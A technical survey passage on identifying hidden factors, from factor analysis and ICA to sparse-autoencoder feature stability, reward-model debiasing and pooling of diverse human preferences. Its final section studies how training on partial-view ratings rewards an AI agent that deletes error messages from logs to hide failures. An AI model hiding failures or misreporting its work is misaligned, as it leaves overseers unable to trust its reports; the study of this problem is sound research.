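An analyst who fits weights on tolls, travel time or overdraft fees starts with a list of things a person might care about, but often nobody has such a list. A company may have a million chatbot replies and people's ratings of them, without knowing which qualities of a reply produced the ratings. It then has to infer those qualities from the raw data, and even unlimited data may not be enough to identify them.

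### Factor analysis and rotation

*Factor analysis* explains many measurements by a few hidden factors:

x = A s + n

Here x is the list of measurements, s the factors and n the noise. The entries of A, called *loadings*, show how strongly each measurement depends on each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, and the factors and measurements each have a variance of 1, the correlation between two measurements is the product of their loadings, summed over the factors.

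Suppose people rate replies on four scales. The table shows two sets of factors that could lie behind the ratings.

| Rating | Kindness | Accuracy | Blend 1 | Blend 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| Patient | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.6 | 0.424 | −0.424 |
| Precise | 0 | 0.6 | 0.424 | −0.424 |

Blend 1 is kindness plus accuracy and blend 2 is kindness minus accuracy, each divided by √2. Replacing kindness and accuracy with these blends turns the axes by 45 degrees. This changes every loading but no correlation. "Friendly" and "patient" still correlate at 0.64, "correct" and "precise" at 0.36, and all other pairs at 0. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that averages and covariances completely describe Gaussian (bell-shaped) data. So if the factors are Gaussian,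 we can't tell whether raters respond to kindness and accuracy or to general effort (blend 1) and a taste for tact over truth (blend 2). Any other angle fits equally well, and with ten factors we would have to choose 45 angles.

The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of an overall score, because any weighted sum of kindness and accuracy is also a weighted sum of the blends. But it matters when someone wants to change one factor without changing the other. For example, a developer who mistakes blend 2 for kindness and raises it by 1 will lower accuracy by 0.71.

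Louis Thurstone proposed in 1935 that analysts choose the rotation with *simple structure*, in which each measurement depends on few factors. That rule picks kindness and accuracy here, but it would pick the same pair, with an equally good fit, if effort and tact were the real causes. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's 1984 warning that investigators tend to name their factors and then treat them as real.

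### Independent factors

Blends of factors that are not Gaussian contain more information about the original factors. Suppose kindness and accuracy are independent and each is either +1 or −1. Blend 1 is then 1.41, 0 or −1.41, and whenever it is 1.41 or −1.41, blend 2 has to be 0. The blends are uncorrelated but not independent, so an analyst can rotate the axes until the factors are independent. This method, called *independent component analysis* (ICA), recovers the factors up to their order, sign and scale.

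The method assumes linear mixing, but real text and images don't depend linearly on their causes. Suppose we measure a reply's length and warmth, and these measurements can be any smooth, invertible function of two hidden factors. We could take length as the first factor and the reply's warmth percentile among replies of the same length as the second. Replies of every length are equally likely to fall at any percentile, so the two factors are independent, and together they determine both measurements. But we could also have started with warmth, or with any mixture of the two, and found a different pair of independent factors. Georges Darmois published this construction in 1952, and Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised it in 1999. Independence is therefore not enough to identify the true factors when the samples are independent of one another and come from one distribution.

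Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result for neural networks that try to separate the factors behind images. Any set of two or more independent factors can be replaced by infinitely many other sets that produce exactly the same data, even though changing one true factor changes every factor in the new set. They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings of each and 50 random seeds on seven datasets. The seed and the settings mattered more than the method. They also found no reliable way to tell, without labels, which models had separated the factors.

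Locatello and colleagues conclude that success depends on assumptions about the data as well as the model. One such assumption limits how much the mixing distorts distances. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, proved that under this assumption an ordinary autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, nearly recovers the factors up to a rotation. ICA can remove the rotation if the factors are independent and not Gaussian. On four image datasets, the autoencoder with ICA scored 0.65 on average for keeping the factors apart, against 0.39 without ICA and 0.59 for the best specialised method. However, the researchers used labels to choose the settings, so the experiment doesn't show how to pick a good model without labels.

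### What restores identifiability

Most other solutions use extra information about how the data arose. The simplest kind is an observed *auxiliary variable*, such as the time, the country or the kind of conversation. Suppose the four ratings come from two kinds of chat, and kindness has twice the variance in the second kind while accuracy has the same variance in both. Kindness and accuracy are still uncorrelated in the second kind, but the two blends have a correlation of 0.33. Only one pair is uncorrelated in both kinds of chat, so the analyst can find the right angle even if the factors are Gaussian. The second kind of chat would not help if both variances had doubled.

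The same idea works for nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof that compares the probability of a measurement x in context c with its probability in a baseline context:

log p_c(x) − log p_0(x) = Σ α_{c,i} q_i(s_i) + constant

Here q_i is a fixed function of factor i, and α_{c,i} measures how much the context changes that factor's distribution. The mixing function is the same in every context, so its contribution cancels. If there are n factors and at least n sufficiently different contexts besides the baseline, any two models that fit the data must agree on the q's up to linear mixing. Linear ICA can then separate them. This recovers q_i, but not always s_i itself. For example, if kindness is a Gaussian factor and the context changes only its spread, q_i is its square, which is the same for a very kind reply and an equally unkind one.

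Measurements over time can also help recover the factors when there are no separate contexts. If kindness drifts slowly and accuracy changes abruptly, today's kindness must be independent of accuracy today, yesterday and the day before. Each delay adds a test that false factors would have to pass, and the percentile construction above generally fails these tests.

An experiment can provide more direct evidence. If an editor makes replies kinder and changes nothing else, the four ratings shift in the proportions 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0. If blend 1 were a real factor and the editor had changed it instead, the proportions would be 0.566, 0.566, 0.424, 0.424. One experiment is enough to determine the angle, provided the editor changes only one factor and doesn't, for example, make a reply kinder by agreeing with a user's mistake, which changes two.

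*Causal representation learning* extends this to factors that influence each other, as when hurry makes a writer both less kind and less accurate. A *perfect* intervention sets one factor independently of its usual causes. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) shows that recovering every factor up to order and scale requires at least one intervention on each. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) proves that perfect interventions can achieve this when the factors influence each other linearly, even if the measurements depend on them nonlinearly. With imperfect interventions, which change a factor without cutting it off from its causes, the analyst is only guaranteed to learn which factors directly or indirectly affect which others. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) describes a case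 in which one experiment may affect several unknown factors and each recovered factor may be mixed with its own causes.

To recover the hidden factors, the experimenter doesn't need to know which one each experiment changed. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves this for two factors, with one perfect intervention on each and some further conditions. According to *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026), knowing which experiments changed the same factor is as informative as knowing which factor each experiment changed, except that the factors' labels remain unknown.

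Without a controlled experiment, an analyst can compare a reply before and after an edit and assume *sparse change*, meaning that most edits alter few factors. A shift of 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 takes one change if the factors are kindness and accuracy, but two if they are blends of these. Another approach uses several *views* of the same thing, such as the text of a message and a recording of someone reading it. The analyst trains two networks to produce matching descriptions of each pair. The matching descriptions can only reflect factors that both views share.

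| Extra information | What stays unknown about the factors, at best |
|---|---|
| Linear mixing and non-Gaussian factors | Order, sign and scale |
| Known contexts that differ enough | Order and a function of each factor, sometimes including its sign |
| Patterns over time | Order, direction and a monotonic rescaling of each factor |
| Perfect interventions on every factor, with linear influences | Order and scale |
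| Sparse change, with linear mixing | Order and scale |
| Several views | Any invertible scrambling of the shared factors |

These methods don't show what the factors mean, so somebody still has to look at examples to find out, for instance, that the second factor is kindness and which end of its scale is the kind one. This takes few labels if only the factors' order, sign and scale are unknown, but many more if the factors are mixed together, because the analyst also has to learn how to separate them.

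### Natural latents

Two models can also make the same predictions with different hidden variables, and it may be enough to know when we can translate between them. This is part of what Wentworth's pointers problem asks. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observed quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that explains why the two are related. A variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it satisfies two conditions:

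- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is an example of a hidden factor. Two well-separated parts of the gas have nothing in common except their temperature, and a thermometer in either part is enough to measure it.

The main theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. The mediator must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and a redundant variable contains only shared information. So if Alice's variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, hers is a function of his, however he built his model.

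Conversely, only natural latents guarantee a translation. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ explains its own relation to X₂, or he could use X₂. If Alice's variable must be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The conditions need only hold approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. Seeing the second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

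In the rent example, the guarantee covers only one of the two hidden variables. If we split many years of payment records into two halves, the user's preference for clearing bills early or waiting explains what the halves have in common. Either half is enough to infer this preference, so it is approximately natural. A user who waits may want to keep a cushion or may be waiting for their salary. Neither half reveals which, so this variable isn't natural. Bob's model could predict every payment correctly without containing this distinction, and no translation would recover it.

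Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. The agents also have to agree on how to split the evidence in two, which is a strong requirement because the split can determine which concepts count as natural. Kindness and accuracy together contain the same information as the two blends, so if one pair is natural, so is the other, and the theorem doesn't determine which pair to use. But if we split many ratings of kindness into two batches, kindness alone is approximately natural and neither blend is. The theorem is therefore useful to an analyst who already knows where to look for a concept, but it doesn't help with finding where to look.

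### Concepts inside trained models

Large neural networks learn factors that nobody specified, and researchers have asked whether retraining a network would produce the same ones. Nelson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A representation is *statistically* identifiable if every training run produces the same one, up to some simple transformation. It is *structurally* identifiable if it also matches the real factors behind the data. Statistical identifiability doesn't imply structural identifiability, because a network could make the same mistake in every run.

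The best-known result for language models is that if two models make exactly the same predictions, and those predictions are varied enough, their last internal layers before the output differ only by an invertible linear map. This leaves at least as much ambiguity as the rotation problem. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) similarly concludes that classifiers with enough capacity recover the relevant factors up to linear mixing, and that recovering each factor separately requires further conditions.

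Real models never match exactly, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models whose predictions are almost identical but whose representations are very different. KL divergence, the usual measure of the gap between predictions, gives little weight to differences in very unlikely outputs. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) instead compares the scores that models compute just before turning them into probabilities. This measure does limit how far the representations can differ.

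Nelson and colleagues measured the mismatch between two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. On a scale where 1 is the full width of the representation, the average mismatch was 0.219 when they could only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. It fell to 0.150 with the best rotation and 0.131 with the best linear map, which still left more than half of the mismatch. ICA, which they applied without comparing the copies, lowered the mismatch from 0.219 to 0.202, about a quarter of the improvement from the best rotation.

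Many researchers look for individual concepts with a *sparse autoencoder*, which describes a network's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They hope that each direction, or *feature*, corresponds to one concept. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if its directions were less than about 46 degrees apart, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions. By this measure, 42 percent of the features were shared. In a larger test on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30 percent.

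Many of the unshared features had a clear meaning, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So researchers can't assume that a second run would find the same feature just because it makes sense.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the features that don't reappear. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, again changing only the starting weights. About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words and punctuation. Removing them did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable features.

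The unstable features also lay in much the same region of the network's internal space in every run. Each run seems to have divided that region differently, which is the rotation problem again. To test whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

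More data didn't solve the problem, since about 8 percent of the features were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. Another type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the network's state less accurately, capturing 83 percent of the variance instead of 89. How stable the concepts look therefore depends partly on the method. Stability is still a useful check, because the stable features nearly disappeared in an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, even though automatic explanations of its features could still score well.

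### Factors behind human preferences

Companies train reward models on human comparisons of chatbot replies, then use those models to train chatbots. A reward model may learn to favour length or flattery, so researchers have tried to separate the factors people care about from those that only accompany them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's internal description of a reply in two. Only the first part can affect the reward, and training strips the second of anything that helps predict people's choices. The resulting model relied less on length and flattery. But if people chose the longer reply throughout the training data, length also helps predict their choices, and this objective alone doesn't keep it out of the first part.

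*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the separation is possible. If the analyst can observe a stand-in for the unwanted factor, such as length, and it affects the data strongly enough, unlimited data determine the factors independent of it, up to an invertible transformation. This is enough for a reward model, which can use those factors without separating them from one another.

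In artificial data, the recovered and true factors predicted each other well, with an average R² of 0.83. In a test on text, the researchers added "Yes, you are right" mainly to preferred answers during training and then varied this pattern. Their model's worst accuracy was 0.63, which is still poor but clearly better than 0.47 for an ordinary reward model and 0.49 for random guessing.

Their second theorem uses differences between annotators instead of a stand-in. It assumes that each annotator's score is a weighted sum of a few factors, and that the weights vary enough from person to person. If one annotator relies on factors 1 to 4 and another on factors 3 to 5, the analyst can recover factors 3 and 4 together, again up to an invertible transformation. The recovered factors are the genuine ones if every annotator relies on all the genuine factors and no unwanted factor influences everyone.

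The experiments didn't test this version, and both conditions could easily fail. If all the annotators like long replies, length will be a shared factor, and hiring more people with the same taste won't remove it. One annotator who ignores length would exclude it, but one who never checks facts would also exclude accuracy.

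## Evidence from people who want different things

Comparing annotators, the people who rate or compare outputs, can help reveal the factors behind their judgements, but only if the dataset records who gave each answer. Developers often ignore this information and fit one reward function to everyone's comparisons, as if one slightly inconsistent person had answered every question.

### What pooling computes

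Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, their instructions or the day of the week. They prove that when there is hidden context, a softmax model fitted to unlimited comparisons of random pairs ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

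Suppose 55 percent of people rank three options A, B, C, and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Option | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

A majority prefers A to B, but B has the highest score, so a chatbot trained on the fitted reward would produce B. B's lead comes from its wins over C, which nobody ranks first, so the result depends on how often C appears. If A and B appear equally often, B scores highest only when C makes up more than 10 percent of the sampled options.

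In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that unlimited data don't remove this dependence. They estimated the preferences of different groups from the answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions, then calculated how the groups would compare the possible answers. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. These comparisons came from a model of the respondents, who had picked only one answer per question.

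Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 55 percent claim to rank the options A, C, B, the scores become 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, and their favourite wins.

A natural alternative is to choose the option with the highest average utility, but anonymous comparisons don't always reveal which one that is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives advice on college admissions and asks its customers whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of customers prefer other content by 1 unit of utility, and the 20 percent who need the grants prefer the information by 6. With β at 1, customers choose the information 41 percent of the time, so pooled training would teach the chatbot to leave it out, even though its average utility is 0.4 higher than that of the other content.

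If every customer preferred the other content by 0.35, they would also choose the grant information 41 percent of the time, and leaving it out would be right. The comparisons can't distinguish these two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people answer without error, no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to softmax and other continuous choice models.

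Pooling can also favour options that few people care much about. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, there are three equally common types of reader. The first values long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, the second at 0, 1 and 4, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average and medium ones 1, but medium summaries win 50.3 percent of comparisons against either.

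Hidden context distorts the pooled ranking less when it affects every option in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context only adds independent noise with the same distribution to each option's utility. The grant example violates this assumption because one option matters far more to some people than to others.

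To detect such cases, they fit a range of utilities to each chatbot reply instead of a single number. They calculate r², the share of the variation in utility that the replies explain. They tried this on a dataset in which some annotators judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they combined the two.

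The ranges can also make a reward model more cautious. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25 percent of prompts written to trick chatbots. Scoring each reply near the bottom of its range lowered this to 13 percent in the more successful version, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. But a wide range doesn't show why people's answers vary, since careless answers would widen it too.

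### What disagreement can mean

Suppose people split evenly between two replies, A and B. It could be that everyone's preference changes from moment to moment. It could also be that half the people firmly prefer A and the other half B. Or perhaps nobody has a preference, and everyone picks at random because the form requires an answer. A developer might average out the noise in the first case, give the two groups different replies in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

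Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which kinds of feedback can distinguish these populations. Score each answer as +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for no preference, and let m be the average score a person would give if they could answer the same question many times. Three quantities then describe the population:

- The *average preference*, μ, is the mean of m across people.
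- *Lasting disagreement*, τ, is the variance of m across people.
- *Hidden abstention*, α, is the share of answers that would be 0 if the form allowed it.

When each person answers once, anonymously, and has to choose, the share choosing A is (1 + μ)/2. This determines the average preference but neither of the other two quantities, which only have to satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits fits the data. For example, an even split (μ = 0) could come from pure noise (τ = 0, α = 0), two firm camps (τ = 1, α = 0), or universal indifference (τ = 0, α = 1).

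Asking the same people again reveals the lasting disagreement:

disagreement between different people − disagreement between one person's two answers = τ / 2

Momentary noise and random picks contribute equally to both kinds of disagreement, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose 70 percent of people choose A and 30 percent choose B. Two different people then disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent, of the time. If people contradict their own earlier answer 12 percent of the time, the difference is 0.30, and the lasting disagreement is twice that, 0.6. Since μ is 0.4, the second limit implies that hidden abstention is at most 1 − 0.6 − 0.4², or 0.24.

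The share of people with no preference could be anywhere from 0 to 24 percent. At one extreme, 58 percent of people always choose A, 18 percent always choose B, and 24 percent have no preference and pick at random. At the other, everyone has a preference, 73 percent favour A, and each person picks their favourite about 94 percent of the time. Both populations choose A 70 percent of the time and contradict themselves 12 percent of the time. A "no preference" button would distinguish them, because people would use it 24 percent of the time in the first population and never in the second.

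The button alone would reveal the average preference and hidden abstention but not lasting disagreement, so an analyst needs both kinds of extra feedback to determine all three. Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking further questions if hidden abstention exceeds a threshold. If it doesn't, they suggest personalising when lasting disagreement exceeds a second threshold, and otherwise treating the disagreement as noise. With both thresholds at 0.15, this means asking further questions for the first of the two populations above and personalising for the second.

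Their tests used only synthetic data generated from the theory's assumptions. With 512 forced answers per question and up to 64 of each of the other two kinds, only the combination of all three kinds reliably led to the right action. The guarantee they prove requires much more data: about 36,000 forced answers, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 answers with the button for one question, at 95 percent confidence and with the same margin from the thresholds as in the simulation. Datasets with a few answers per question fall far short of either amount, so analysts would have to pool similar questions or concentrate on a few important ones.

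The theory depends on two assumptions that could fail with real people. The first is that people without a preference pick each option equally often. If they tend to pick whichever comes first, even the average preference is uncertain. The second is that repeated answers are independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, and if everyone in the 70:30 example did so, lasting disagreement would appear to be 0.84 however random the first answers were. Lasting disagreement also doesn't have to reflect different values, because two annotators may consistently interpret the instructions differently.

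### Finding the types

If people differ in lasting ways, an analyst may want to identify the groups. A *mixture model* assumes a few types of people, each with its own reward function, and estimates both the reward functions and the share of people in each type. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) examines what data this requires when each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

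Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the opposite weights. Whichever two options an analyst offers, one half prefers the first as strongly as the other half prefers the second, so the choices split evenly for every pair. A population of indifferent people would give the same answers, and so would one divided over something else. If each person makes only one two-way choice, adding more people doesn't help the analyst tell these populations apart.

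Choices among three options can reveal the types. Suppose half of people value A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half at −2, 0 and 2. With β at 1, every pair still splits evenly, but when people pick one of the three, 44 percent choose A, 12 percent B and 44 percent C. Indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem by the econometrician Jeremy Fox and colleagues. It shows that one such choice per person is enough to determine the distribution of weights if there are unlimited people, the options vary enough, people's tastes don't affect which options they see, and the softmax model is correct.

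Two-way choices can also work if the analyst knows which answers came from the same person. In this example, someone who picks A over B also picks B over C 79 percent of the time, while an indifferent person does so half the time. But determining one person's weights exactly takes at least as many different questions as there are features, and realistic reward models have a great many features.

To fit the types, Chidambaram and colleagues alternate between two steps. They calculate how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, then train a separate language model for each type, giving more weight to the annotators who probably belong to it. They tested this on simulated people who each had one of three personalities and made one choice. Two of the personalities were exact opposites. When people chose between two options, the models correctly predicted the opposed personalities' preferences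 52 and 55 percent of the time. With three options, both figures rose to 58 percent, while accuracy for the third personality fell from 65 to 63 percent. Models trained with the true types reached 76 and 77 percent for the opposed personalities.

The number of types is also an assumption. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously, so the types only approximate them.

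### Learning about a new person

An assistant can adapt to a user it can identify, but it has few answers from a new user. Most methods therefore learn from earlier users how preferences tend to vary, then use the new user's answers to narrow down the possibilities. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), for example, the system asks a new user to compare a few pairs of screens, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to earlier users who would probably have answered the same way.

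Other methods describe each person by their weights on a few shared reward functions, although these functions may have no clear meaning because of the rotation problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a distribution over the new person's weights, which represents how uncertain they still are after a few answers. *PerSPL* (2026) adds responses that the model labels itself to the person's answers, though this could reinforce an early mistake.

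The gains on data from real people have been small. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, train the shared functions and a common set of starting weights so that a small adjustment fits them to a new person. On PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, their method correctly predicted new users' preferences 65.2 percent of the time, against 64.2 percent for a pooled model. On comparisons of Reddit summaries, it scored 69.6 percent against 67.8. Most of the other personalised methods they tested barely beat the pooled model, and some did worse.

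In one version of their method, accuracy for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst was only 38 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. This may reflect chance rather than unusual tastes, because PRISM has only about six conversations per person. If the model were right 65 percent of the time for everyone and each user had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37 percent.

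Many systems personalise a reward model by putting a user's earlier choices in its prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models use the information about which replies the user preferred. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples, which reverses the user's apparent tastes, and 86 percent of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the examples in some way, since including them raised training accuracy from 48 to 97 percent in one case. They may have relied on other clues, such as the topics a user had asked about.

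Wang and colleagues instead use each comparison to adjust a small set of the model's weights towards the chosen reply and away from the rejected one. Swapping the labels reverses the adjustment, so this step always preserves the direction of the preference. Their method improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best alternatives, though the users in two of their benchmarks had artificial preferences.

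Response times can provide further information. In the model used by Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences lead to faster choices. For a fixed threshold,

gap in utility = average choice / (2 × average response time)

where a choice counts as +1 or −1. Sun and colleagues trained a small language model on most of the 42 participants in an experiment about food and tested it on the rest. With 16 examples from the new people, response times raised its accuracy from 63 to 71 percent.

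They call it "fundamentally impossible" to adapt to new people from two-way choices alone, but their proof covers only a simplified one-layer network. That network averages a person's choices and applies a fixed linear rule, which can't correct for the nonlinear relation between preferences and choice probabilities. Fitting the softmax model to each person avoids this limitation, and Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied two-way choices determine that person's weights.

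### Deciding how to weigh people

Even a perfect estimate of everyone's preferences wouldn't determine what to do when one policy has to serve them all. In the first example, the pooled model chose B, but A beats each of the other options by majority vote. The choice between majority rule and Borda count depends on what counts as fair. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses building rules like these into training.

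Shirali and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward. They object to some other rules, such as maximising the reward of whoever is worst off, because comparisons don't reveal the zero point of anyone's rewards. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its choices but can change which group is worst off. They prove that, under mild conditions, a rule that combines people's rewards for each option separately avoids this problem only if it is a weighted sum.

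Estimating the average requires some information about the annotators. If each annotator compares two pairs, the analyst can estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct the pooled model. If every type compares every pair, the analyst can recover the correct average from the cases where all the types agree. Suppose three types prefer A to B by 4, −1 and −1. Two of the three prefer B, but the average favours A. Under the softmax model, all three types choose A 7.1 percent of the time and B 1.0 percent of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 2, which is the sum of 4, −1 and −1.

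This method would discard about 92 percent of the comparisons in the example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method in a broad class that trains a policy directly on comparisons must also ignore disagreements in order to find the right policy with unlimited data. Learning a separate reward function for each type and then averaging them avoids discarding these comparisons, but it takes more training and storage.

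Chidambaram and colleagues prefer to minimise the largest regret of any group. Regret compares each group's outcome with its own best outcome, so the zero point doesn't matter. This rule can still disagree with the average rule. If only 10 percent of the college chatbot's customers needed the grant information, the average rule would leave it out, because it would be worth 0.3 less on average than the other content. Leaving it out would give those customers a regret of 6, while including it would give everyone else a regret of 1, so a developer minimising the largest regret would include it. In a simulation based on polls from four countries, this approach reduced the worst-off country's regret from 3.18 under a pooled model to 1.73.

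Both rules compare the strength of different people's preferences, which choices alone can't establish. Suppose one person picks A 95 percent of the time and another picks B 73 percent of the time. If β is 1 for both, their gaps are 3 and 1, and the average favours A. If the first person is instead three times as careful, both gaps are 1 and the average favours neither. In the model behind the response-time method, a careful person with a mild preference takes longer to choose than a careless person with a strong one, so response times could help distinguish them. But people may also take longer because they read slowly or were interrupted.

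Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. The rent assistant can often avoid the question by paying different users' rent on different days. But its developer has to answer it when choosing a default payment day for new users, because a late payment would mildly annoy some of them and an early one would leave others overdrawn.

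## Evidence from judges who cannot see the outcome

A user who gives the rent assistant a thumbs-up may know only that the app displayed "payment sent". If the transfer later bounced, the rating reflects that message rather than the hidden variable, which is whether the rent was paid. Training on such ratings can reward an assistant for appearing to succeed.

Suppose an AI agent installs software, and a judge rates its work by reading a log. Success is worth 10 and failure −10. If the log has no error messages, the judge believes with probability 0.9 that the installation succeeded, so they rate the work 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If the log has an error message, they rate it −10. Two agents each succeed half the time, but one leaves error messages in the log and the other deletes them.

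| Agent | Average rating | True value | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports failures | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hides failures | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Both agents are equally useful, but hiding failures raises the average rating by 9. If hiding failures took a little extra effort, the agent that hides them would be worse but still get the higher rating.

### Hiding failures and proving successes

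Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers fit a reward function to people's judgements and train a system to maximise it. The usual method assumes that judges see everything, so it takes the rating of 8 as the value of whatever actually happened. In the table, and in general,

average rating = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

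An agent shows *deceptive inflation* compared with another agent if the judge rates it higher on average and overestimates it more. The agent that hides failures fits this definition, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone.

Judges can also underestimate an agent. Suppose an agent always succeeds, but its clean log gets a rating of 8 when the work is worth 10. If the agent instead prints a long log proving that the installation worked, having to read it lowers the work's value to the judge to 9, but the rating rises to 9. Training therefore favours the long log, even though the judge would be better off without it. Lang and colleagues call it *overjustification* when an agent reduces the judge's underestimate in a way that lowers the true value. They compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

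They prove that if the state always determines what the judge sees, an agent that gets the best possible ratings but isn't truly the best must show at least one of these faults, compared with a truly best agent whose ratings are lower. This follows from the formula, because if the rating is higher and the true value is lower, the overestimate must be larger or the underestimate smaller.

Changing how much the judge trusts clean logs reduces one fault but worsens the other. If the judge believed them with probability above 0.95, the reliable agent would have no reason to print the long log, but an agent would gain even more by hiding failures. The problem would disappear if the judge reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how each agent behaved, which Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic. Such a judge would rate the hiding agent's clean logs 0 and the honest agent's 10, and both agents would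 average 0.

### What remains unknown when the judge's beliefs are known

A better method could account for what the judge believes on seeing each log. Let s be the value of a success and f the value of a hidden failure. The judge's rating of a clean log then gives one equation:

0.9 s + 0.1 f = 8

The true values, s = 10 and f = −10, satisfy it, but so do s = 0 and f = 80. A system that adopted the second pair would fail on purpose and delete the evidence. More ratings wouldn't help, because the judge sees the same clean log in both cases.

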